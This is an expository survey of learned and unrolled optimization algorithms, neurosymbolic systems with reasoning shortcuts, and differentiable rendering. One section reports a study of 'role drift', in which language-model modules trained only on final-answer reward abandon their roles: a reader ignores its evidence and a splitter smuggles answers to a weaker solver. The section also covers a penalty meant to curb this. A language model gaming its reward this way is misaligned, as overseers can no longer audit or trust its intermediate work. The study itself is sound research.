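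They also unrolled coordinate descent, a faster algorithm that updates one entry of the code at a time. A classifier using codes from ten learned steps misclassified 1.42 percent of handwritten digits. Running the original algorithm to convergence reduced the error to 1.33 percent but took about 18 times as much computing time.

### How training can void the proof

ISTA is proven to converge for every signal. Gregor and LeCun wanted LISTA to produce good codes only for signals like those in the training set, and they warn that it is not guaranteed to converge if it runs for more steps than it did in training.

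Gradient descent on ½Lx², the earlier example of a conditional guarantee, shows how a learned step size can fail on new problems. Each iteration multiplies the error by 1 − ηL, where η is the step size. Suppose every training problem has L = 1. A step size of η = 1 then solves each of them in one iteration, and since the loss is zero, a smaller step cannot improve it. On a new problem with L = 3, the factor is −2, so an error of 1 grows to 1,024 after ten iterations. A designer who expects values of L up to 3 could fix η at 1/3, which is safe for all of them. But on the problems with L = 1, each iteration would then leave two thirds of the error, and 1.7 percent would remain after ten.

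Many unrolled networks have separate parameters for each layer, which makes their intermediate results harder to trust. Suppose the training problems have L = 1 or L = 3, and the network has two layers with step sizes 1 and 1/3. It solves both kinds of problem exactly, but when L = 3 the first layer doubles the error and the second removes it. Reversing the step sizes keeps the error from ever growing. Both orders give zero loss, so training doesn't favour the reversed one.

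### Ways to recover a guarantee

One approach is to work out which parameters allow convergence and build that restriction into the network. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, assumed that each signal comes from a true code with few nonzero entries of limited size. They wanted to recover that true code, which is a different goal from ISTA's. In the two-element example, the true code is (1, 0), whereas ISTA converges to (0.9, 0). They proved that if a noise-free LISTA network converges to the true code uniformly for all such signals, and W₂ stays bounded, then in the later layers

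W₂ − (I − W₁A) → 0 and θ → 0

The first condition holds because a layer that receives the correct code must leave it unchanged. Since b = Ax, (W₁A + W₂)x must equal x. The threshold must go to zero because it subtracts the same amount from large and small entries, and no matrix can compensate for that for entries of every size.

Chen and colleagues then imposed the first condition on every layer, a restriction they call weight coupling:

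x ← h_θ( x + W₁(b − Ax) )

For sufficiently sparse signals, they proved that some choice of matrices and thresholds keeps the error after k layers below

sB·e^(−ck) + Cσ

where s is the largest number of nonzero entries, B their largest size and σ a bound on the noise. The positive constants c and C depend on A and s. The bound shrinks by a constant factor per layer until only the noise term is left, whereas ISTA generally converges at a rate of 1/k.

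The theorem shows that good parameters exist, but as Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro object in *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks* (2023), it doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Training came close when Chen and colleagues trained 16-layer networks to recover 500 unknowns from 250 measurements. Even in ordinary LISTA, the matrices approached the coupling and the thresholds approached zero. The coupled version was as accurate as ordinary LISTA at the last layer.

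Coupling the matrices requires a known dictionary A. *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) points out that LISTA left its matrices uncoupled because its original setting did not assume that the dictionary was known.

In *ALISTA*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019) went further and computed the matrix from A before training, so that W₁A is as close to the identity as possible. Training sets only a step size and a threshold for each layer. For a network of the size that Chen and colleagues used, that is 32 numbers, compared with about six million in a LISTA network with separate matrices for each layer. In *Neurally Augmented ALISTA*, Behrens, Sauder and Jung (2020) say that ALISTA keeps the theoretical guarantees of classical sparse recovery. But its parameters suit the average signal and often aren't the best for a particular one, so they added a small network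 that chooses the parameters for each signal.

*Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (2019) reports that ALISTA failed in the paper's setting, and proposes keeping the original dictionary and training only the step sizes. According to the survey *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022), this approach can outperform standard LISTA.

A safeguard leaves the learned parameters unconstrained and checks each step when the network is in use. If a layer's result fails a test of progress, the program discards it and takes a step of the classical algorithm instead. In the example with L = 3, the learned step from 1 to −2 raises ½Lx² from 1.5 to 6, so the program rejects it and takes the classical step with η = 1/3, which reaches 0. The test must require enough progress, because ever smaller improvements can stall before they reach the solution. With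 a suitable test, the method converges for every problem that the classical proof covers, no matter how badly training went.

Safeguarding adds a check to every iteration, and on unfamiliar problems the program may reject so many learned steps that it is no faster than the classical algorithm. Sambharya and Stellato (2024), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, note that safeguards guarantee eventual convergence but give no tight bound on the error after a fixed number of iterations. Such a bound matters for a robot's controller, for example, which may only have time for a few iterations.

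Hadou and colleagues changed the training instead. They required each layer to reduce the distance to the solution, or the size of the gradient, by a fraction ε on average over the training problems. They proved that as the number of layers grows, the smallest gradient reached along the way has an expected size of at most

(1/ε)·( ζ + δM/(1 − δ) )

Here ζ is a sampling error that shrinks with more training data, δ is the probability that a layer violates its constraint, and M is the largest possible gradient. The result holds for problems like those in training. For other problems, the bound grows with the distance between their distribution and the training distribution.

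The bound can be loose. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, the bound is a fifth of M even with unlimited data. With the same ε, ten layers together need to reduce the distance to the solution by only 40 percent.

The experiments are more encouraging. Hadou and colleagues trained ten-layer networks to find sparse codes for small greyscale photographs. LISTA was equally accurate at the last layer with and without the constraints, but without them the distance to the solution barely changed across the intermediate layers. By contrast, the LISTA networks of Chen and colleagues improved gradually from layer to layer, though on different data and from a different starting point. When Hadou and colleagues added noise to the photographs, the constrained network's error grew slowly, while ordinary LISTA had a larger error at every noise level. Adding noise between the layers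 during training did not make LISTA as robust as the constraints did.

The last approach gives a statistical guarantee. PAC-Bayesian theory (PAC, "probably approximately correct") treats training as choosing a probability distribution over parameters, from which the user draws a network at random. *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (Sucker, Fadili and Ochs, 2024) bounds the average loss on new problems by the average loss on the training problems plus a remainder. The bound holds with high probability over the choice of training problems, and the remainder vanishes as their number grows. The guarantee is therefore weak when the training loss is high.

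Sambharya and Stellato trained LISTA and several variants by minimizing such a bound directly. For a fixed number of iterations, they could guarantee better performance than the corresponding classical algorithms achieved in tests. But the guarantee doesn't cover individual problems. If 99 problems in 100 have L = 1 and the last has L = 3, a step size of 1 solves 99 percent of them immediately. A correct bound on the share of solved problems can then be reassuring even though the error on the remaining problem doubles in every iteration. The guarantee also stops holding if problems with L = 3 become more common.

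The choice between a classical algorithm and a learned one depends on whether rare failures are acceptable. *Learning to optimize* (Chen, Liu and Yin, 2024) recommends the classical algorithm with the best worst-case guarantee if the algorithm has to solve every problem in a class. Learning is useful when someone repeatedly solves similar problems and has many examples of them.

### Medical images from few measurements

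Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is a demanding application because doctors need the images to be right even in rare cases. The scanner measures how strongly different wave patterns contribute to the image. Taking fewer measurements shortens the scan, but the software then has to find an image that fits incomplete data, usually by assuming that the image is sparse after a suitable transformation.

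ADMM-CSNet, which Monga and colleagues describe, unrolls the alternating direction method of multipliers, a classical algorithm for this problem. Training sets the transformations and the weight of the sparsity penalty. The network reached the same accuracy as conventional iterative methods with 10 percent less data and was about 40 times as fast. With 20 percent of the measurements, it beat the best other deep networks by about 3 decibels, or roughly half the squared error.

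Researchers have also unrolled algorithms for X-ray tomography, which improved the images from low-dose scans. Monga and colleagues note that the features such a network extracts may not be the best ones for detecting disease. Another group therefore added a network that detects lung nodules and trained the two together, which gave better results than earlier methods.

Average accuracy is weak evidence that a particular lesion is real. The lecture notes *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026) warn that learned methods often give up explainability or convergence guarantees, and that doctors need to know that the method did not create an abnormality they see in the image. Learned methods can also lose details, as in a 2019 study cited by Sucker and colleagues, where a purely learned method failed to reconstruct the crucial details of a medical image. The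 study's own network takes only steps that reduce a known objective, so its convergence could be proved.

In *On Instabilities of Deep Learning in Image Reconstruction and the Potential Costs of AI*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) systematically tested six networks, including an unrolled one for MRI, for such failures. Some almost undetectable changes to the input caused severe artefacts. Small structures, such as a tumour, could be missing from the reconstruction, and some networks produced worse images when they received more measurements.

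Later studies disputed how much this distinguishes neural networks from classical methods. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Neural Networks*, searched for the most harmful changes to the measurements and compared networks with total variation minimization, a classical method with proven robustness. They found standard networks resilient to both these changes and random noise. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, found that classical sparsity-based methods are also vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes. In their tests, learned and classical methods lost similar amounts of accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data.

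A convergence guarantee applies to the optimization problem, so it does not ensure that the reconstructed image matches the patient's anatomy. Two images, one with a small lesion and one without, can fit an incomplete scan equally well. Which image the algorithm produces then depends on its assumptions about typical images, whether those were written by people or learned by a network.

### Reading the learned parameters

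Monga and colleagues argue that an unrolled network remains interpretable because it is still the original algorithm with better parameters. Some evidence supports this. Gregor and LeCun let a simple one-layer network learn the shape of its thresholding function, and the result was very similar to the soft threshold, with slightly rounded corners. In the networks of Chen and colleagues, the falling thresholds correspond to a sparsity penalty that starts high and gradually weakens, a schedule engineers had already used in classical algorithms.

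Ben Sahel, Bryan and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Unrolled Recovery in Sparse Biological Imaging*, describe a LISTA-based network that sharpens microscope images. Some of its learned filters resemble the microscope's blur of a single point of light, which is what the corresponding matrix in ISTA contains. They caution that learned weights can be harder to interpret than those in ISTA, and that the network no longer explicitly solves the sparse recovery problem. The network also performs worse on images from a microscope with a substantially different blur.

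The intermediate codes are less reliable. Each ISTA iteration improves the estimate, but in the ordinary LISTA networks of Hadou and colleagues, the sum of the code's absolute values, which the sparsity penalty is supposed to reduce, hardly changed between the first layer and the ninth.

If each layer has its own free matrices, the thresholds are not identifiable. Doubling both the input and the threshold of h_θ doubles its output. Doubling W₁, W₂ and θ in one layer and halving W₂ in the next therefore leaves the network's final codes unchanged, although the threshold and intermediate code in the first of the two layers are twice as large. Weight coupling rules this out because it requires W₂ = I − W₁A, and doubling both matrices would break the equation. In tests by Chen and colleagues, this restriction did not reduce the accuracy of the final result.

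## Fixed logical rules over learned perception

An unrolled network can double a threshold in one layer and compensate in the next, so the threshold is wrong only in scale. When the intermediate values are words such as "pedestrian", the same freedom can let the network attach a word to the wrong thing. This happens in neurosymbolic systems, where a neural network identifies named properties, called concepts, in an image and a rule module draws a conclusion from them. The training data usually contain only the correct conclusions, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive.

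### SATNet and image Sudoku

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) builds a network layer around the maximum satisfiability problem. The goal in this problem is to set yes-or-no variables so that they satisfy as many clauses as possible from a list, where a clause is a condition such as "a or b". A Sudoku grid has 81 cells that can each hold one of nine digits, so 729 variables describe it. One clause might forbid the first two cells of a row from both holding a 3.

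The best yes-or-no values change only in jumps, so SATNet replaces each variable with an arrow of length one in a space of many dimensions. A special arrow T stands for "true". A variable whose arrow points the same way as T is true, and one whose arrow points the opposite way is false. At an angle θ in between, the variable has a probability of 1 − θ/180° of being true. Apart from a scaling factor, the solver turns the arrows v to minimize

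Σⱼ ‖ Σᵢ sᵢⱼvᵢ − T ‖²

where sᵢⱼ is the weight of variable i in clause j. For the clause "a or b", the expression between the bars is a + b − T. Its squared length is 1 if at least one of the two variables is true and 9 if both are false, so breaking the clause is costly. The arrows of the given cells stay fixed, and the solver turns the others one at a time until they settle. As in OptNet, the gradient comes from the conditions that the finished solution satisfies.

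People chose the solver, the variables and a limit of 600 clauses. The layer learned the weights s from 9,000 puzzles and their solutions, so it had to discover the rules of Sudoku itself. It solved 98.3 percent of 1,000 new puzzles, while the better of two conventional networks solved 15.1 percent.

In a harder version, the given digits were handwritten images. A recognition network read each image and passed its guess to SATNet, and the two trained together. They solved 63.2 percent of new puzzles. Wang and colleagues estimated that a perfect solver would solve about 74.7 percent, since the recognizer can read 99.2 percent of digits correctly and a puzzle has about 36 of them. The recognizer apparently learned what each digit means just from solving puzzles.

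In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020) found another explanation in the published code. The loss compared all 81 output cells with the solved grid, including the cells given at the start. SATNet copies the given cells from input to output, so for these cells the loss compared the recognizer's guess with the correct digit. This makes no difference when the input consists of symbols, because the copied cells are always right. With images, this comparison trains the recognizer on the labels that should be withheld.

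When Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss, the recognizer never did better than chance and the system solved no puzzles. Even when the loss included those cells and so leaked their labels, eight of ten runs failed completely. In the two that worked, the recognizer first learned the digits from the leaked labels, and SATNet learned the rules only afterward.

The rules of Sudoku apply equally to every digit, so swapping every 3 with every 7 turns a valid grid into another valid grid. Without the leak, only the labels of the initially empty cells connect an image to its digit, and the system can use these labels only after it has learned some of the rules.

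Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, broke this circular dependency by first sorting the images into nine groups by shape, without using labels. SATNet can learn the rules with arbitrary group names, and training with an additional loss then matches the groups to the digits in the labelled cells. The method works only if the sorting is at least about 88 percent accurate, and four of ten sorting runs fell short. Topan and colleagues also traced SATNet's frequent failed runs to its software and fixed the problem.

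| Experiment | Puzzles solved from symbols (%) | Puzzles solved from images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 98.3 | 63.2 |
| Rerun with the leak, average of ten runs | 97.6 | 11.9 |
| Rerun without the leak | 97.6 | 0 |
| Images sorted first, without the leak | not applicable | 64.8 |

Later systems also learned without the leaked labels. *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints* (2024) describes one whose learned constraints converge to the true rules. In *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025), Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues trained a network to learn the rules as costs, without using a solver during training. An exact solver then completed the puzzles, with 100 percent accuracy on hard puzzles given as symbols. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) describes a network with no built-in solver that learned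 to read 99.36 percent of the given digits correctly. It needed about 85 passes through the data to begin recognizing them, compared with one pass when it had their labels.

### Reasoning shortcuts

In many neurosymbolic systems, people write the rules and training only has to teach the network the concepts. DeepProbLog, a widely used example, computes the probability of a conclusion y for an image x as

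p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) · p(c | x)

For an input x, the network gives p(c | x), the probability of each combination of concepts c. The rule gives p(y | c), the probability of a conclusion y given those concepts, which is zero if y contradicts the rule. The system therefore always obeys the rule, but it applies the rule to the concepts the network predicts, which may be wrong.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training conclusions as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. Let β be the rule and α a relabeling, which turns the true concepts g of a scene into the ones the network reports. The loss cannot distinguish the relabeling from the truth if

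β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g in the training data. The concepts are then not identifiable, just like the speed and the correction factor whose product gave the right distance, and more data of the same kind do not help.

Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go. A network that labels every pedestrian a red light and every red light a pedestrian still makes the car stop in exactly the right scenes. A scene can contain neither, only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both. The network has to label the first kind correctly, because only "neither" gives "go". For each of the other three kinds, any of three labels gives "stop". So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 relabelings have a perfect loss, and only one is correct.

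The swap causes harm when someone reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. If a person crosses the road while the light is green, the swapped network reports a red light and no pedestrian, and the ambulance drives on. A formal check that the vehicle always stops for a "pedestrian" would not reveal the fault, because it relies on the same wrong concept. In the overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) add that people are likely to overlook the problem because in ordinary logic programming a symbol has the meaning its name suggests.

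Additional information reduces the number of relabelings that fit:

| Training information | Relabelings that fit |
|---|---|
| The stopping rule only | 27 |
| Also, different scenes must get different descriptions | 6 |
| Also, correct actions for the ambulance, which stops only for pedestrians | 4 |
| Also, a pedestrian label for every scene | 4 |
| Also, labels for both concepts in every scene | 1 |

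Each row combines the stopping rule with only that row's information. With the ambulance's actions, the network can still misreport a red light, but only when a pedestrian is present. Separate detectors would also rule out every unintended meaning if each detector's input contained only its own kind of object, but a camera image shows pedestrians and traffic lights together.

### When the rules are enough

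Whether a rule forces a network to learn the intended concepts depends partly on the training examples. Suppose one network reads both images in a pair of handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. If the data include every pair, the network has to read each 4 as a 4, because two 4s must add up to 8. But Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, point out that if the only pairs are 0 with 6 and 2 with 8, the network can read them as 3 with 3 and 5 with 5.

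Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, trace reasoning shortcuts to symmetries, which are relabelings that turn every solution of the rules into another solution. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, objects that their definition assumes every concept has the same set of values, whereas realistic tasks mix colours, shapes and sizes. Xu lets each concept have its own relabeling and gives conditions under which symmetries account for all the alternative solutions. When they don't, relabeling can't turn some of these solutions into others.

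Xu then trained models on digit arithmetic. In 40,000 evaluations, the models gave the right result from wrong digits 94 times, always when the correct product was zero, the only result that was ambiguous under the theory. Since 0 × 5 and 0 × 3 are both zero, misreading the second digit doesn't change the result. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, all the shortcuts moved to 7. Ordinary misreadings would also give the right result in such cases, but they would explain only 6.2 cases per model, compared with the 9.4 observed. Twelve further results were ambiguous under another version of the analysis, but no shortcuts appeared at any of them, so models don't always learn a shortcut that the rules permit.

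The models in Xu's experiment rarely misread digits and still got the right result, because most arithmetic results constrain the digits tightly. Driving rules constrain their concepts far less. According to Xu, the driving benchmark BDD-OIA uses 20 independent yes-or-no concepts to determine four actions. The concepts can combine in 1,048,576 ways but the actions in at most 16, so each combination of actions corresponds on average to at least 65,536 combinations of concepts. Xu also proves that, for rules in a compact general form, even deciding whether a symmetry exists is computationally hard.

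### Remedies and their costs

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. Andolfi and Giunchiglia tried to make do with very few labels by using prototypes. Their network maps each image to a point in space, and a concept's prototype is the average point of its labelled examples. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the more probable that concept becomes. The rule still trains the network on unlabelled images, while the labelled examples help tie each concept to the correct name.

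The table gives the concept score (F1) for DeepProbLog. It runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false detections.

| Task | Without labels | With prototypes | Labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of digits, only some pairs in training | 0.04 | 0.96 | one per digit |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 0.25 | 0.94 | one per concept |
| Driving scenes (BDD-OIA) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 126 |

The result on the driving images is poor, even though each of the 126 had 21 labels. It also varied between runs by about as much as its average. The theory behind the method assumes that images of the same concept lie closest to the same prototype, which is easier to achieve with digits than with street scenes. Missing labels also lowered the score on the coloured shapes, to 0.65 with one concept unlabelled and 0.42 with two.

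Other remedies need fewer labels or none. A reconstruction loss makes the network rebuild the image from its concepts, so that different scenes need different descriptions. An entropy term rewards more varied concept predictions. Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared these remedies on the digit sums with full labels for the digits 4 and 9. They also tested semantic loss and logic tensor networks, which penalize the network during training for breaking the rule.

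| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy term | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| All images of 4 and 9 labelled | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The designer can also train the same concepts on a second task. For example, the sums alone allow a network to read 0 and 6 as two 3s, and 2 and 8 as two 5s. Adding the products rules out this reading, because they would be 9 and 25 instead of 0 and 16. This requires another rule and another set of correct conclusions, and the second task has to distinguish the concepts that can be confused in the first.

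If nothing can settle the meaning, the system can at least report its uncertainty. In *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026) average a trained model's concept probabilities over all relabelings that preserve the output. In the traffic example, a network that was certain of a red light would now give a probability of one third each to a pedestrian only, a red light only, and both. The car still stops, because all three cases require it, and the ambulance's designer can see that the network cannot distinguish them. On digit tasks, this averaging gave better-calibrated probabilities with one model than an ensemble of deliberately different models did. But it doesn't recover the right concept, and it is exact only if the relabelings are true symmetries of the data.

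*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker et al., 2025) proposes giving up joint training. Instead, a large pretrained model identifies the concepts without further training, and a fixed program draws the conclusion. The best system of this kind beat the jointly trained ones on two of five tasks and lost on the other three, by up to 31 percentage points on leaf identification. The gap narrowed as the pretrained models got larger. Those tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now several generations old.

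Stein and colleagues also examined questions that only the jointly trained system answered correctly. On the three tasks they checked, its intermediate concepts were right in 0, 14 and 16 percent of these cases. For the leaves, most human judges disagreed with its descriptions of edge and shape. In some cases the program was imperfect, so only a wrong description could lead to the right answer. Much of the system's advantage therefore came from wrong concepts, though these figures cover only a selected group of questions, not its overall performance.

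### Language models that abandon their roles

A module can also keep the final answer right by doing another module's work. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, call this role drift and studied it in two systems built from language models. The modules exchanged text, and the only training signal was whether the final answer was correct. Cao and colleagues trained them with REINFORCE, which estimates policy gradients from rewards, so no gradient passed from one module through another.

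In the first system, one module writes a search query, a fixed search tool finds a passage, and a reader answers a yes-or-no question from that passage. To test whether the reader used the passage, Cao and colleagues replaced it with one that implied the opposite answer. For a question about whether two mountains are in the same state, for example, the new passage placed Mount Diablo in Nevada instead of California. During training, the share of cases in which the reader followed the new passage fell from 0.86 to 0.54, close to the 0.506 expected from a reader that ignores the passage. Accuracy on the original questions rose over the same period. The search tool sometimes returns a wrong passage, so answering from memory was often safer.

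In the second system, a splitter breaks a question into simpler ones for a solver to answer. The splitter sees the source passages but is supposed to leave the answering to the solver. Before training, 14 percent of its sub-questions contained the final answer, so the solver only had to copy it. After training, 60 percent did. Cao and colleagues had deliberately made the solver much smaller and weaker, with 0.5 billion parameters against the splitter's 7 billion, which increases the training incentive to put answers in the sub-questions.

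Their remedy, Role Anchor, uses the effect of each module's instructions. For every possible next token (a word or part of a word) v, it computes

u(v) = log p(v | role prompt) − log p(v | neutral prompt)

The method subtracts the average of u over the most likely tokens and compares the result with that of a frozen copy from before training. The average squared difference is the module's penalty. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus λ times the penalties of all modules.

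Suppose the passage supports "no". Before training, the reader gives "yes" and "no" equal probability under the neutral prompt, and its role prompt makes "no" four times as likely as "yes". If training makes the two answers equally likely under both prompts, the role prompt has lost its effect and the penalty is 0.48. If training instead raises the odds of "no" to 2 to 1 under the neutral prompt and 8 to 1 under the role prompt, the role prompt still multiplies the odds by four and the penalty is zero. The module can therefore improve without penalty as long as its role prompt keeps its effect.

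| Average of three runs, near the end of training | Reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Reader system, correct answers | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Reader follows changed evidence | 0.589 | 0.869 |
| Splitter system, correct answers | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Sub-questions containing the answer | 0.596 | 0.143 |

The penalty modestly reduced the reader's accuracy, though in a separate comparison a very weak penalty raised it from 0.34 to 0.41. The loss was much larger for the splitter, where ordinary training improved accuracy by 0.310 and training with the penalty improved it by only 0.057. On average, the penalty removed 86 percent of the gain, with a spread of 19 points across runs. Cao and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent learning had consisted of the splitter performing the solver's task.

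This conclusion assumes that the penalty blocks the shortcut without hindering legitimate learning. The parameter updates only partly support this assumption. The penalty removed the movement towards the shortcut, but the remaining updates had almost no consistent direction, which could mean that the module was learning little. The loss of accuracy also depends on λ. At the strongest setting, accuracy was 0.35, which would preserve about a third of the gain if the starting accuracy was the same.

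Cao and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy is often worth accepting. A reader that relies on memory will give outdated answers when the documents change, and nobody can audit a chain of sub-questions that already contains the answer. But the penalty preserves only what the role prompt did before training, so the prompt must already produce the intended behaviour. The penalty also requires access to the model's weights and token probabilities, which rules out models available only through an online service. Cao and colleagues also expect role drift outside language models. For example, a vision module trained together with a robot's controller could output whatever coordinates make the controller succeed instead of reporting where objects are.

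## Renderers that recover a scene from images

A renderer is a program that applies the laws of perspective and reflection. It takes the shapes in a scene, their materials, the lights and the camera, and computes the image that the camera would record. Inverse graphics recovers the scene from photographs. The program renders a guessed scene, compares the result with the photographs, and adjusts the scene by gradient descent until the two match. Perspective and reflection constrain the description of a scene more tightly than a traffic rule does, because they determine the colour of every pixel. A traffic rule reduces a street scene to "stop" or "go", so many wrong descriptions of the street fit it.

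Scene parameters have familiar names, such as position and reflectance, so people hope to read and edit the recovered scene. Li (2019) argues in *Differentiable Visual Computing* that building knowledge of such properties into a model allows better control and interpretability than deep learning does.

### Gradients at the edges of objects

Most of a renderer's arithmetic is smooth, except at visible edges. If a white shape covers a fraction *a* of a pixel and the background has a brightness of 0.2, the pixel's correct brightness is the average over its area, 0.2 + 0.8*a*, so the gradient with respect to *a* is 0.8. A renderer usually estimates this average from sample points. Each point is either white or dark, and a tiny movement of the edge almost never changes a point's color, so automatic differentiation returns a gradient of zero. Using more points improves the image but leaves the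 gradient at zero.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Rasterizer*, smoothed the image itself. Their renderer builds objects from triangles, and each triangle covers each pixel to the degree

sigmoid(±d²/τ)

where sigmoid is the S-shaped curve used for soft ranks, d is the distance from the pixel to the triangle's nearest edge, and τ is a temperature. The sign is positive inside the triangle and negative outside. At their default τ of 0.0001, a pixel 0.01 units outside the triangle counts as 27 percent covered, and one equally far inside as 73 percent. A softmax then blends the triangles' colours and gives nearer triangles more weight. The ordinary image returns as both temperatures approach zero. The blurring has an advantage, because even hidden triangles receive a gradient. Liu and colleagues used this to train a network that predicts a 3D shape from one photograph, without any 3D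 shapes as training targets.

Edge sampling, Li's method, leaves the image sharp and adds the missing part of the gradient:

dI/dp = ∫ (∂f/∂p) dA + ∫ Δf · V dℓ

Here I is the pixel's brightness, p is any scene parameter, and f is the brightness at a point. The first integral covers the pixel's area, where automatic differentiation works. The second runs along the edges, where Δf is the difference in brightness between the two sides and V is how fast the edge moves as p increases. In the example, the first integral is zero and the second is (1 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.8. The program estimates the second integral by picking random points on edges and tracing light on both sides.

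The same method handles shadows and reflected light, whose edges depend on the surface point. The gradients are correct on average, but rendering with them took roughly 10 to 20 times as much computation. The method also assumes that no surfaces intersect and that the scene has no point lights or perfect mirrors. Jumps cause similar problems in simulated collisions.

Zeng, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering*, describe two later improvements. Reparameterization changes variables so that the program doesn't have to sample the edges. Path-space methods pick an edge first and trace light from there towards both the lamp and the camera, which avoids searching for edges at every bounce. *Rasterized Edge Gradients* (2024) describes ray tracers as principled but computationally demanding, and counts Mitsuba 3, a widely used physically based renderer, among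 them.

### Scenes without surfaces

Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF*, avoided hard edges by representing a scene as a kind of coloured fog. A neural network takes a position and a viewing direction and returns a density σ and a colour c. For each pixel, the renderer samples points along a ray from the camera and adds up

C = Σᵢ Tᵢ (1 − exp(−σᵢδᵢ)) cᵢ, with Tᵢ = exp(−Σⱼ<ᵢ σⱼδⱼ)

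where δᵢ is the distance between neighbouring samples. The bracket is the opacity of sample i, and Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past the samples in front of it. People fixed this formula, and training sets the network's weights.

The designers also made the density depend only on position, while the colour may change with the viewing direction, as it does on shiny surfaces. This guarantees that every rendered view shows the same shape, whatever the weights, though that shape may be wrong.

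*3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) replaced NeRF's network with one to five million blurry ellipsoids called Gaussians. The renderer sorts them by depth and blends them with nearly the same formula as NeRF. Training adjusts each ellipsoid's size and rotation separately, and a fixed formula combines them, so every update gives a valid ellipsoid. Gradient descent can't create or remove Gaussians, so a hand-written routine copies, splits and deletes them during training. The method rendered 134 images per second, compared with 0.06 for the best earlier variant of NeRF, at similar quality.

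| Scene format | What training adjusts | What a person can read and edit |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles with materials, as in Mitsuba 3 | corner positions, reflectance, roughness, lights | all of these separately |
| NeRF | network weights | density and colour at any point, but only to read; single weights have no clear meaning |
| Gaussian splatting | position, size, rotation, opacity and colour of each Gaussian | all of these, but the colour mixes material and light |

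Engineers can reason about where a rendering of a mesh might fail. Mildenhall and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how to do this for NeRF, which stores a scene in a network's weights.

### Dark paint or weak light

Suppose a wall reflects 80 percent of the light that reaches it, and the light has a strength of 0.5. The wall's brightness is 0.4. A wall that reflects 40 percent under a light of strength 1.0 looks the same. Halving all reflectances and doubling all lights leaves the brightness of every directly lit matt surface unchanged from every viewpoint, so more photographs under the same light don't help to separate reflectance from light strength. Only their product is identifiable, as with the speed and the correction factor.

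Light that bounces off two such walls could distinguish the cases, because its brightness would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 in the first and 1.0 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 in the second. But *Modeling Indirect Illumination for Inverse Rendering* (2022), whose method accounts for bounced light, still calls the ambiguity inevitable.

Researchers therefore often rescale the recovered reflectance to match the true values before scoring it, as *MaterialFusion* (2024) does. This hides part of the error. *Diffusion-Based Material Regularization for Physics-Based Inverse Rendering* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores with and without rescaling for computer-generated objects, whose true materials are known. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNR) in decibels, where an increase of 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error.

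| Method | Reflectance, rescaled | Reflectance, as recovered | Image under new light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-PBIR, no learned prior | 25.72 | 22.67 | 27.83 |
| *MaterialFusion* | 24.28 | 15.65 | 20.20 |
| Ling and colleagues, without material penalty | 26.63 | 23.79 | 28.94 |
| Ling and colleagues, full method | 27.83 | 27.04 | 32.02 |

Without rescaling, the squared error of *MaterialFusion*'s reflectance is about seven times as large. This matters when placing the object in a new scene with its own lights, because a surface with half its true reflectance will look half as bright as it should.

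Shadows cause a related error. If the program records a shadow as dark paint, the dark patch stays in place when the lamp moves. Graphics researchers call this baking light into the material. The error is hard to measure directly on real objects because that requires true values for their materials and lighting, which *Objects With Lighting* (2024) describes as difficult, if not impossible, to obtain at large scale in natural environments. Benchmarks therefore use additional photographs of the same object under different light.

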